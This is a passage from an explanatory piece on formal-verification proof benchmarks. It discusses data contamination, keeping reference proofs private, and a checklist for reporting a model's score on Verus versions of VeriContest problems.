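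Delaying publication suits projects that developers already plan to release. Yang and colleagues obtained Atmosphere before its code was public, although it was released soon after their experiments began. They call for more projects outside the training data, and their method for extracting tasks works on any project that builds with Verus. Adding tasks this way would take less work than writing each set from scratch. To compare editions of a benchmark, a tester should run at least one older model on both the old and new tasks.

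Unlike most other tests, proof benchmarks can be graded without an answer key, because Dafny or Verus can check any proof. A builder can publish the code and specifications, keep the reference proofs private, and still let anyone run the test. Keeping the proofs private slows exposure but doesn't prevent it, because other people may publish their own solutions. It also stops outsiders from comparing a model's proofs with the originals, unless the builder runs the comparison for them.

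### A checklist for reporting a score

A score is much easier to interpret if the report gives the test conditions. The table below applies a checklist to Opus 5.5's result on the Verus versions of the 50 VeriContest problems.

| What to report | Entry for this score |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, from 527 to 1,777 lines |
| Rules for passing | Code and specification unchanged, and no unproved assumptions |
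| Tasks that need no annotations | Not reported, but probably none, given the length of the proofs |
| Final score | 49 of 50 (98%), with a 95% interval of about 90% to nearly 100% |
| First-attempt rate | 18 of 50 (36%), with an interval of about 24% to 50% |
| Attempts and feedback | Up to ten attempts, with the chance to revise after each failure |
| Earliest public proof | May 2026 in Verus; no search reported for related proofs in other languages |
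| Training cutoff | Not reported; the model came out after the proofs did |
| Files, search and supplied examples | No tools; the model received only the specification and code |
| Fine-tuning on related tasks | Unknown, because this is a commercial model |
| Direct tests for recall | None reported on the Verus proofs |

These entries rule out lookup but not recall. Recall could explain any of the 18 first-attempt passes, and it may have helped with later ones. But Serbanuta and colleagues matched 47 of the 50 problems to their Lean versions, and Opus 5.5 had proved all of those with no published Lean proofs to recall. It may not have needed to remember the Verus proofs either. To find out whether it used them anyway, a tester could compare its 49 successful proofs with the reference proofs. Long identical passages would be hard to explain by chance.
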